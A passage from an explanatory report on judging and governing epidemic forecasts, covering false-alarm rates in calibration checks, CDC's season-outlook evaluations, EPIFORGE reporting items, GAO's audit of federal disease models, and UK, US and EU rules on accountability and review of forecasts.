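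In practice, a miss one week makes a miss the next week more likely, but all these calculations assume it doesn't. If an agency issues a forecast for three weeks ahead every week and admissions jump unexpectedly, it will already have issued its forecasts for the next three weeks, and all of them may miss. A calibrated model whose misses always came in runs of three would still miss 5% of the time, but it would trigger the three-in-ten rule in about 13% of ten-week periods. Across 52 jurisdictions, that would mean nearly seven false alarms instead of 0.6.

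Using one-week-ahead forecasts for the alarm reduces this problem, although a model that follows a rise slowly can still miss several weeks in a row. Statistical corrections for longer forecasts make real faults harder to detect. The correction in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* raises the e-value threshold for a forecast three steps ahead from 20 to about 60. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) describes another correction that reduces the test's power. An agency can estimate its false-alarm rate more realistically by testing its rule on archived forecasts from several past seasons.

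Forecasts for different states also tend to miss in the same weeks. This doesn't change the average number of false alarms, but there may be none for months and then a dozen at once. A dozen simultaneous alarms are more likely to have one national cause, such as a new variant or a change in reporting, than a dozen local ones.

Adding more alarms also makes false alarms more likely. Valentin calculates that ten independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a roughly 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. For safety-critical uses, Valentin also describes tests that reject only overconfident models. The three-in-ten rule likewise detects only overconfidence, since intervals that are too wide won't trigger it. The agency therefore needs the WIS comparison to detect a model whose intervals are too wide to be useful.

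### What to do after an alarm

An alarm should start a review, not switch the model off automatically, because the alarm may be false and the fallback may be performing even worse than the model.

The first step is to check the data, which is usually quick. Analysts can compare the saved data with the latest version, count the hospitals that reported, and confirm that the model received the right file. If an early count was wrong, they can rerun the forecast on the corrected data. A tested method for estimating revisions is safer than a guess. *Real-time Forecasting of Data Revisions in Epidemic Surveillance Streams* describes one such method, Delphi-RF, which predicts a range for the final value of an early count.

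If the data are sound and outcomes fall both above and below the intervals, the agency can widen the intervals. Suppose a model's errors follow a normal distribution and its 95% intervals cover only 80% of outcomes. Each end then needs to move about 53% further from the central estimate, so a range of 100 to 300 around an estimate of 200 becomes about 47 to 353. Ten weeks are too few to choose the amount of widening well, because seven hits in ten are compatible with true coverage anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Data from other states and past seasons will help. Widening is a poor remedy if the interval was too low every time it missed, since the central estimate is probably too low as well.

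The agency should switch to the fallback if the model has done worse than the fallback over the same weeks, or if it keeps predicting too high or keeps predicting too low and nobody knows why. If the fallback is failing too, the agency should withhold the forecast, as CDC did with COVID-19 cases in December 2021. Officials then lose their advance warning, so they need a threshold on current counts to act on until the forecast resumes.

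Whatever the agency decides, it should tell users, including anyone who has already acted on the earlier forecasts. For example, it could write: "In four of the last ten weeks, the outcome was above our 95% range. We are using the national ensemble until we find the cause. Please review any staffing plans based on forecasts we have issued since 1 December." A hospital that has cut night shifts because of the forecasts needs to know this before the general public does.

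The agency should retire a model that has failed to beat the baseline over a whole season, including a rise and a fall, unless someone finds the cause and fixes it. A repaired model is in effect a new one, so it should go through another trial before anyone relies on it.

### What CDC's season outlooks show about criteria

Each August, CDC publishes an outlook for the coming winter's COVID-19, flu and RSV, and it later publishes an evaluation of that outlook. These evaluations show how much a verdict on a forecast can depend on the criterion used. The outlook's record is not evidence about machine-learning forecasts, because the outlook combines expert judgement, past data and scenario projections.

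For 2024–25, experts expected the combined peak in hospitalisations to be similar to or lower than the previous winter's. CDC put the chance of this at nearly 80%, according to the American Hospital Association's *CDC expects similar or lower number of hospitalizations in respiratory disease* (2024). The target was broad because "similar" meant within 20%, so a peak up to 20% higher would have counted as a success. The outlook was a forecast, and evaluators can score it as one, because it gave a probability for a future event, although CDC's *2024-2025 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* states that it was "not intended as a prediction or a forecast".

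The combined peak for flu, COVID-19 and RSV was 19.3 hospitalisations per 100,000 people in a week, compared with 21 the year before. Experts had considered this range the most likely, giving it a 54% chance. But flu was much worse than they expected, and CDC classified the season as high-severity for the first time since 2017–18. The combined peak stayed within that range only because the COVID-19 and RSV peaks were lower than the year before.

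In 2025–26, the total was again as expected, but one disease was not. By then, CDC had revised the previous year's combined peak to 19.5.

| | 2024–25 peak per 100,000 | Expected for 2025–26 | 2025–26 peak per 100,000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 19.5 | Within 20% | 16.6 | −15% |
| COVID-19 | 4.2 | Within 20%, or higher | 2.0 | −52% |
| RSV | 3.9 | Within 20% | 3.0 | −23% |

CDC also correctly expected a moderate flu season. It acknowledged the COVID-19 error, but the combined figure could hardly have revealed it, because COVID-19 accounted for only 2.0 of the 16.6 hospitalisations per 100,000 in the peak week. With flu and RSV unchanged, the COVID-19 rate could have been anywhere from 1.0 to 8.8 and the total would still have been within 20% of the previous year's.

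The CDC's COVID-19 outlook was still too high shortly before the winter peak. A CDC presentation of 19 December 2025, included in the Center for Outbreak Response Innovation's *CORI Community of Practice November Special Session* (2026), shows that the agency had dropped "or higher" from the outlook because no new variant able to evade immunity had emerged. The agency still expected, with moderate confidence, a peak similar to the previous winter's. The peak came about two weeks later, at less than half that level.

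Forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus also overestimated COVID-19. Metaculus' *Respiratory Outlook Update December 2025* (2025) gives an expected peak of 3.5 for COVID-19, which was 1.5 too high, and 3.1 for RSV, which was 0.1 too high. Because the forecasts are numbers, anyone can calculate these errors without deciding what "similar" means.

CDC's evaluation of its RSV outlook shows why evaluators should set their criteria in advance. In March, CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook* (2026) put the rate for the week ending 21 February at 3.2, which was within 20% of the previous peak of 3.9 (18% lower). CDC's later evaluation gives 3.0 for the same week. That is 23% below the peak, but CDC calls it "approximately 20% lower" and consistent with the outlook. Rounding in the rates can't explain the difference, because even the smallest fall consistent with them, from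 3.85 to 3.05, would be 21%.

If evaluators can raise a 20% error limit to 23% after seeing the result, readers can't tell how far they would have raised it for a larger error, even though the extra three percentage points would hardly matter to a hospital. The data source matters too, because the COVID-19 peak in 2024–25 was 4.2 per 100,000 in one surveillance network and 5.5 in the national reporting system.

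CDC again expects a similar combined peak in 2026–27, according to The Pulse of NH's *What vaccines doctors say you may need for respiratory virus season*. If "similar" still means within 20%, the peak should be between 13.3 and 19.9 per 100,000. CDC could make the next evaluation much more informative by publishing a separate range for each disease now, along with the data source and version date it will use.

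## Who should review forecasts and answer for their use

CDC writes and evaluates its season outlooks. In the latest evaluation, it passed an RSV forecast that fell outside the agency's own 20% limit. An outside reviewer would have had less reason to be lenient. Agencies need to decide who checks a forecast before anyone acts on it, and who must explain the decision afterwards.

### Four jobs and the records they leave

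The main UK guidance on checking official analysis is the Government Analysis Function's *AQuA Book* (2025). It describes four roles. A commissioner requests and uses the analysis, an analyst carries it out, an assurer checks it, and an approver confirms that the checks were good enough. One person can hold several roles on a small project, but the analyst and the assurer must be different people. If a committee fills a role, one member is still accountable for it.

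Epidemic forecasts often come from outside the agency that uses them, as FluSight's do, so a slightly different division suits them better:

| Person | Job | What they must be able to show afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Modeller | Makes the forecast and states its assumptions and weaknesses | The dated forecast, the versions of the data and code behind it, and every manual change |
| Agency analyst | Checks the data, scores past forecasts and writes the briefing | The scores, the briefing as sent, and any warnings to the official |
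| Official who decides | Sets the threshold for action and makes the decision | The threshold and its date, the forecast they saw, and their reasons for any departure from the plan |
| Outside reviewer | Tries to reproduce the forecast and looks for faults | What they tested, what they could not test, what they found, and who paid them |

These records matter because a bad outcome doesn't show whether anyone made a mistake, or who did. Suppose a group of hospitals has agreed to open a surge ward whenever the chance of running out of beds is above 20%. The ward stays shut, and more patients arrive than the hospitals have beds for.

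| What the records show | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| The briefing gave a 25% risk, and the director kept the ward shut without giving a reason. | The director |
| The forecast gave a 25% risk, but the briefing contained only the central estimate. | The analyst |
| The forecast gave an 8% risk after the modeller changed the model without telling anyone. The old version would have given 25%. | The modeller |
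| The forecast gave an 8% risk. The analyst had warned that the model kept predicting too few patients, and the director went on using it. | The director |
| The reviewer approved the model for use during surges but had tested it only in quiet weeks. | The reviewer |
| The forecast gave a 15% risk, and surges had followed about 15% of such forecasts in the past. | Nobody, since about one in seven such forecasts should precede a surge |

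Without the records, the director would probably take the blame in all six cases. The records can also show that a decision was bad even when no harm followed, such as ignoring a 25% risk in a week when no surge came.

### The EPIFORGE checklist

*Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* (Pollett, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) presents EPIFORGE 2020, a checklist of 19 items that researchers should report when they publish an epidemic forecast. The organisers invited 69 modellers and users of models to judge a draft list, and 46 took part. The panel scored each item from 1 to 10 for importance over three rounds. The organisers kept items that averaged at least 8, dropped those below 5, and took the rest to a final meeting in January 2020.

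These items matter most to someone who has to make a decision:

| Item | What the researchers should report | Why a decision-maker needs it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Whether they made the forecast in real time or afterwards | Tests on past data can make a model look better than it is. |
| 8 | The type of model and its assumptions, including any about future interventions | A forecast that assumes schools will stay open may be no use if they are about to close. |
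| 12 | A comparison with a simple benchmark, where possible | It shows whether the model adds anything. |
| 13 | How far ahead the forecast reaches, and why | The forecast has to reach as far ahead as the decision requires. |
| 14 and 15 | The uncertainty, with an explanation in plain language | A central estimate alone can hide a serious risk. |
| 16 | A time-stamped version number, if they publish the results as data | It helps to prove that the forecast came before the outcome. |
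| 17 | The weaknesses of the data and methods | It suggests when to distrust the forecast. |

Pollett and colleagues wrote the checklist for research papers but think people could use it for forecasts published elsewhere. CDC's written summary for Thanksgiving week in 2026 would do well on some items because it gave the forecast date and the target week and included a warning that many hospitals had sent incomplete data. It would fall short on item 14 because it gave no probability for its range. Abu Dhabi's claim that AI had predicted an early flu season would do much worse, failing even items 8 and 13.

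A forecast can be fully reported and still be poor. If a model's 95% intervals contained only 60% of past outcomes, its developers could report this and complete all 19 items, but nobody should use the model. Developers can also keep their data and code private if they give a reason. None of the items covers who will monitor the model after publication or who will decide what to do with the forecast.

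It also matters whether researchers follow the EPIFORGE checklist. Pollett and colleagues point out that many medical journals already require checklists for other types of study, such as clinical trials, and that reporting improved as a result. This is encouraging, but their article introduced EPIFORGE, so they couldn't measure its effect.

A good test of compliance would score forecasting papers from before and after October 2021, when the checklist came out. It would also compare journals that require the checklist with journals that don't, because reporting may have improved after the criticism of COVID-19 models even without the checklist. The scorers should try to run the code as well as check that a link exists, because a completed form can link to code that no longer works.

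### What US auditors found

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked whether outsiders could reproduce the government's models. Its report *Infectious Disease Modeling* (2020) covers ten models of Ebola, Zika and pandemic flu, seven from CDC and three from ASPR, the health department's office for emergency preparedness. GAO examined how the agencies developed and checked models in general, rather than machine learning in particular.

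CDC had not published the code for four of its seven models, while ASPR had published the code for all three of its. CDC's modellers said that some publication formats made code hard to share, that they had lacked time to produce a user-friendly version, or that they would provide the code on request. Providing code on request is a poor substitute for publishing it, because the person who wrote it may have left by the time someone asks. Since 2002, the health department's guidelines had required agencies to be open enough for an independent reanalysis, but CDC's own guidelines didn't mention models or code.

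Testing was also limited. Four of the ten models were tested for accuracy only with a sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the results change when the inputs change. This can show that a model is highly sensitive to its inputs, but not that its results are accurate. CDC's flu modellers explained that they had projected events that never happened, such as a pandemic with no countermeasures, so they had no real outcomes to compare with their projections.

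Two Zika estimates show what a comparison can reveal:

| Estimate | Predicted | Observed later |
|---|---|---|
| CDC: added risk of microcephaly, a birth defect, after infection in the first trimester | 0.88–13.2% | 8.3% in one study and 10% in another |
| ASPR: new cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, in Puerto Rico | 191–305 | 123 |

CDC's estimate was correct, but this is weak evidence that the method was accurate, because the top of the estimate's range was 15 times the bottom. ASPR correctly predicted an increase but overestimated its size.

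GAO made two recommendations, and the health department agreed with both. One was that CDC should adopt guidelines to make its models fully reproducible. GAO has since closed it as implemented, citing changes that include CDC's forecasting centre, which opened in January 2023 and shares its code publicly. These changes are progress, but GAO's explanation doesn't report a repeat of the original test, so it doesn't show what share of recent models an outsider could reproduce. CDC's practices also don't bind the universities and companies that submit forecasts to FluSight.

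The other recommendation, still listed as open, was that the department routinely monitor and report on how its agencies coordinate their modelling. According to the latest update on GAO's page, the department was still developing a process for this in February 2025, nearly five years after the audit. The department is slow with other recommendations too. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) reported that, as of June 2026, the department had yet to implement 38 priority recommendations and had implemented only four since May 2025.

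Poor coordination makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. CDC and ASPR had a written agreement on modelling, but it expired in 2018, and they never formed the steering committee it mentioned. Staff said they still followed its substance. That may work while the same people stay in their jobs, but if two agencies gave a minister conflicting forecasts, it would be unclear who should resolve the difference.

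### Which official rules cover a forecast

The table compares the *AQuA Book* with a 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the EU AI Act, and a 2024 modelling guide from WHO, OECD and the World Bank.

| Rules | Do they cover an epidemic forecast? | Main requirement | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AQuA Book* | Yes, if a UK government body produces or commissions it | Independent checks in proportion to the risk | Senior officials in each department |
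| OMB memorandum | Its strictest rules do, if a US federal agency uses AI forecasts as a main basis for important decisions | Testing, an impact assessment, monitoring and human oversight | Each agency's chief AI officer, who answers to OMB |
| EU AI Act | Its high-risk rules probably don't, unless the system also does something on the Act's list | Risk management, documentation and human oversight for high-risk systems | National authorities |
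| International modelling guide | Yes, as advice | Nothing binding | Nobody |

#### The UK

The *AQuA Book* has the widest scope because it applies to all government analysis, whether the model is mechanistic, statistical or based on machine learning. It uses "shall" for mandatory steps and "should" for steps that analysts can skip if they explain why. Independent checking is mandatory. Most of the advice on machine learning is optional, including automatic checks for unexpected behaviour and a plan for when to retrain. The person who approves the model must consider its risks and may arrange regular reports on its "health".

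Departments should also publish a list of their most important models at least once a year. They can leave a model out for reasons such as national security, commercial interests, or the risk that people would change their behaviour if they knew about it. The last reason could easily apply to an epidemic forecast, and an agency could misuse it to hide an embarrassing one. The department's director of analysis has to agree to each omission, and the department has to record the reason.

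No regulator approves a forecast before a department uses it. The accounting officer, usually the department's most senior civil servant, is accountable for having proper checks, and Parliament's auditors can ask about them later. The department can therefore act quickly, but a serious weakness may be found only after it has done harm.

#### The United States

OMB's memorandum sets strict requirements for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a significant effect on things such as health, safety or civil rights. OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact doesn't include epidemic forecasts, but the list isn't exhaustive. A machine-learning forecast would probably qualify if CDC used it to decide which states received scarce antivirals, but probably not if it only appeared in a weekly bulletin.

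The definition of AI includes machine learning of any complexity, but not systems that follow only rules written by people. The requirements may therefore not cover some mechanistic models, even if officials use them for the same decisions as machine-learning models and a bad one could do just as much harm.

For a high-impact use, the agency must:

- test the AI before using it, in a way that reflects real conditions
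- assess its expected benefits, data, costs and possible harms, and compare it with the existing process
- have someone in the agency who didn't help to develop the AI review this assessment
- get a signature from the person who accepts the risk
- monitor the AI, train the people who use it and provide suitable human oversight
- give people affected by its decisions a way to appeal, where appropriate

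An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them, an exemption that would suit a one-season trial of a new forecast. The memorandum applies only to federal agencies, so a state health department or a private hospital can use the same model without meeting any of these requirements.

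Divisions of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), including CDC, had until 3 April 2026 to meet the requirements for high-impact AI, according to HHS's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025). They had to stop using any tool that didn't comply by then. A board of senior officials oversees major decisions about AI and meets at least twice a year, which is enough for setting policy but too infrequent for dealing with a forecast that fails in the middle of a flu season.

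These rules apply only to tools that the department classifies as high-impact. FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, reported that researchers and advocates had questioned the lack of high-impact entries in the department's 2025 inventory of AI uses. According to FedScoop, the department had presumed that a tool for extracting data from notices about separated families was high-impact, but then decided it wasn't, partly because its output wasn't a principal basis for decisions.

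An agency could easily make the same argument about a forecast. An ASPR official told GAO's auditors that models are never the sole source of information for a decision. A forecast can still be the main reason for a decision, though this is hard to prove. One test is to look at weeks when the forecast and the current counts supported different decisions. If officials followed the forecast in nine of ten such weeks, the agency would struggle to argue that the forecast was a minor input.

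The Federation of American Scientists warns that federal AI governance could become fragmented, leaving the people most affected unevenly protected. This could plausibly happen with forecasts, since two agencies could use the same model in similar ways but classify it differently.

The number of tools that need classifying is growing. HHS reported 271 uses of AI in fiscal year 2024 and expected nearly twice as many in 2025. CDC counted 103 by the end of 2025. A CDC description of its AI work includes FluSight because some FluSight teams use machine learning. These counts cover only federal projects, so they don't show how many state health departments use AI or how much any official relies on it.

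#### The European Union and the World Health Organization

The EU AI Act treats only some uses of AI in health as high-risk, including systems that triage emergency patients and systems that public authorities use to decide who can receive essential services such as healthcare. A forecast of next month's flu admissions in a region does neither. If a hospital adapted the same software to decide which patients to treat first, the high-risk rules could apply. The classification depends on what the system is for, so an agency should recheck it whenever someone finds a new use for the forecast.

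Countries can ignore the World Health Organization's (WHO) advice. Columbia University's *WHO, OECD, and World Bank Call for More Holistic Tools and Collaborations* reports that a 2024 guide by the three organizations proposes that governments make modelling a permanent part of policymaking and establish active communication between modellers and officials. These relationships are easier to build before an epidemic than during one. Under the guide's disclaimer, readers are responsible for how they use the material. WHO has also issued guidance on using models in vaccination decisions. Immunization Economics, a website for specialists, describes it as a first resource for national advisory groups and programme managers.

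### Confidential data

Publishing everything behind a forecast would let anyone check it, but some data could identify patients. If a county has one flu admission in a week and the file gives the patient's age and hospital, a neighbour may be able to work out who it was. Suppliers may also want to protect their code. Pollett and colleagues accept that researchers can have good reasons to withhold data or code, and ask them to state their reasons.

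Privacy is a weak reason for secrecy when a model uses only weekly state totals that the government already publishes. When the model uses patient records, the agency can still publish the forecasts, their scores and the code, along with artificial data so outsiders can check that the code runs. An outside reviewer could run the model on the real records inside the agency's secure system and publish the findings. This would have been a reasonable compromise for California when it withheld the data behind its intensive-care projections.

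Even full openness doesn't guarantee that anyone will review a forecast's code. An agency may publish 10,000 lines that go unreviewed because it pays nobody to read them.

### Reviewing a forecast in time

A forecast can stop being useful before a careful review is finished. CDC's modellers told GAO that they once had 12 hours to give decision-makers an answer. During outbreaks, they sometimes replaced the agency's formal clearance with an informal review, or documented a flu model in a journal only after officials had used it.

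Slow review also makes a forecast less useful. If flu admissions are rising by 75% a week, as they did in late December 2025, a hospital with 200 this week will have 350 next week. If review takes that week, the forecast arrives after much of the increase has happened, and a three-week forecast covers only two more weeks.

For a weekly forecast, it is best to review the model before the season starts. The Government Analysis Function advises that when analysts repeat an analysis, checks on each run should focus on the data, settings and model version. An analyst could do these checks in about an hour each week. A major change to the model would need a fuller review, and the agency could use the previous version in the meantime.

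When a disease is new, there is no chance to review a model in advance, so the agency may have to use one that nobody outside the team has checked. It should tell the official exactly which checks it skipped. It should also set a date for completing them, because an emergency model can otherwise stay in use for months without a proper review.

### Buying a forecast

An outside supplier may forecast better than an agency's own staff could, as Google's FluSight results suggest, but the agency can't pass on its responsibility. Under the *AQuA Book*, a department that commissions outside work remains accountable for meeting the requirements.

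The agency also needs staff who understand the models it uses. ASPR once used FluTE, a flu model developed with federal research funding. According to GAO, the model didn't work on ASPR's computers until software engineers modified it. It also came without a description of its parameters, so the modellers had to read the source code to find out what they meant. An agency with a closed commercial model and no modellers would have had neither the code nor the skill to do this.

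Depending entirely on in-house staff is risky too. When Zika arrived, the CDC division responsible for the disease had no suitable modellers and had to borrow from the three or four available elsewhere in the agency. Few local health departments could afford even one. But they need someone who can score a model's forecasts, compare them with a baseline and recognise problems in the data, even if nobody there can build a model.

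If the supplier won't share its code, OMB allows agencies to test the system by sending it questions and examining the answers, or by giving the supplier test data and collecting the results. The first method is safer because a supplier that receives the test data could train its model on them, which OMB advises agencies to prevent. For an epidemic forecast, the agency can avoid the problem by collecting predictions for future weeks and scoring them once those weeks have passed.

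The contract should require the supplier to announce changes to the model, provide an archive of past forecasts, let an outside reviewer test the system and give enough notice before withdrawing. Even a winning team may not return the next season, as Google's absence from FluSight's listed contributors in November 2026 suggests.

### What a signature is worth

Many rules for AI require a person to approve its use or oversee its output. This requirement can prevent harm, but it can also give the organisation someone to blame without making the forecast safer.

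Suppose that 10 of every 100 forecast briefings contain a serious error. A director who reads them carefully catches four, so six get through. The agency then adds an approver, who catches three. If the director now trusts the approver's signature and stops checking, seven errors get through, one more than before, even though the process appears safer.

An approver may also sign a forecast without much thought because it matches what they expect. Time limits review too, since spending five minutes on each of 52 state and territory forecasts would take more than four hours every week.

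Formal checks can fail even in organisations that take them seriously. The UK Department for Education's quality checks missed an error in its school funding allocations for 2024–25. The department investigated, then commissioned and published an independent review. That was the right response, and organisations are more likely to respond this way when people can admit mistakes without losing their jobs.

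An agency can test whether its approvers catch errors. The UK's energy department trains staff with a deliberately sabotaged model. A health agency could do the same with old briefings by adding faults such as an out-of-date data file, a missing warning or a scenario labelled as a forecast. If approvers find 18 of 20 planted faults, the agency has good reason to rely on their approval. If they find only 6, they need more time, better training or a shorter list of things to check.

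The approver also needs the power to stop a forecast from being used, and a fallback to replace it. If the only alternative to signing is a crisis, the approver will nearly always sign. OMB requires that the independent reviewer's comments go to the person who accepts the risk, so that person can't later claim not to have known about the problems. But the reviewer works for the same agency and may be reluctant to hold up a project that senior staff want. For decisions that could lead to deaths, at least one reviewer should come from outside the agency.

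A signature is most useful when it confirms something specific, because "Approved" alone is vague. For example, the approver could write, "I have confirmed that the data run to 7 November. I have read the reviewer's two objections, and I accept this model for staffing decisions until 31 January." The approver should answer for those statements, but not for a coding error that only the modeller could have found.
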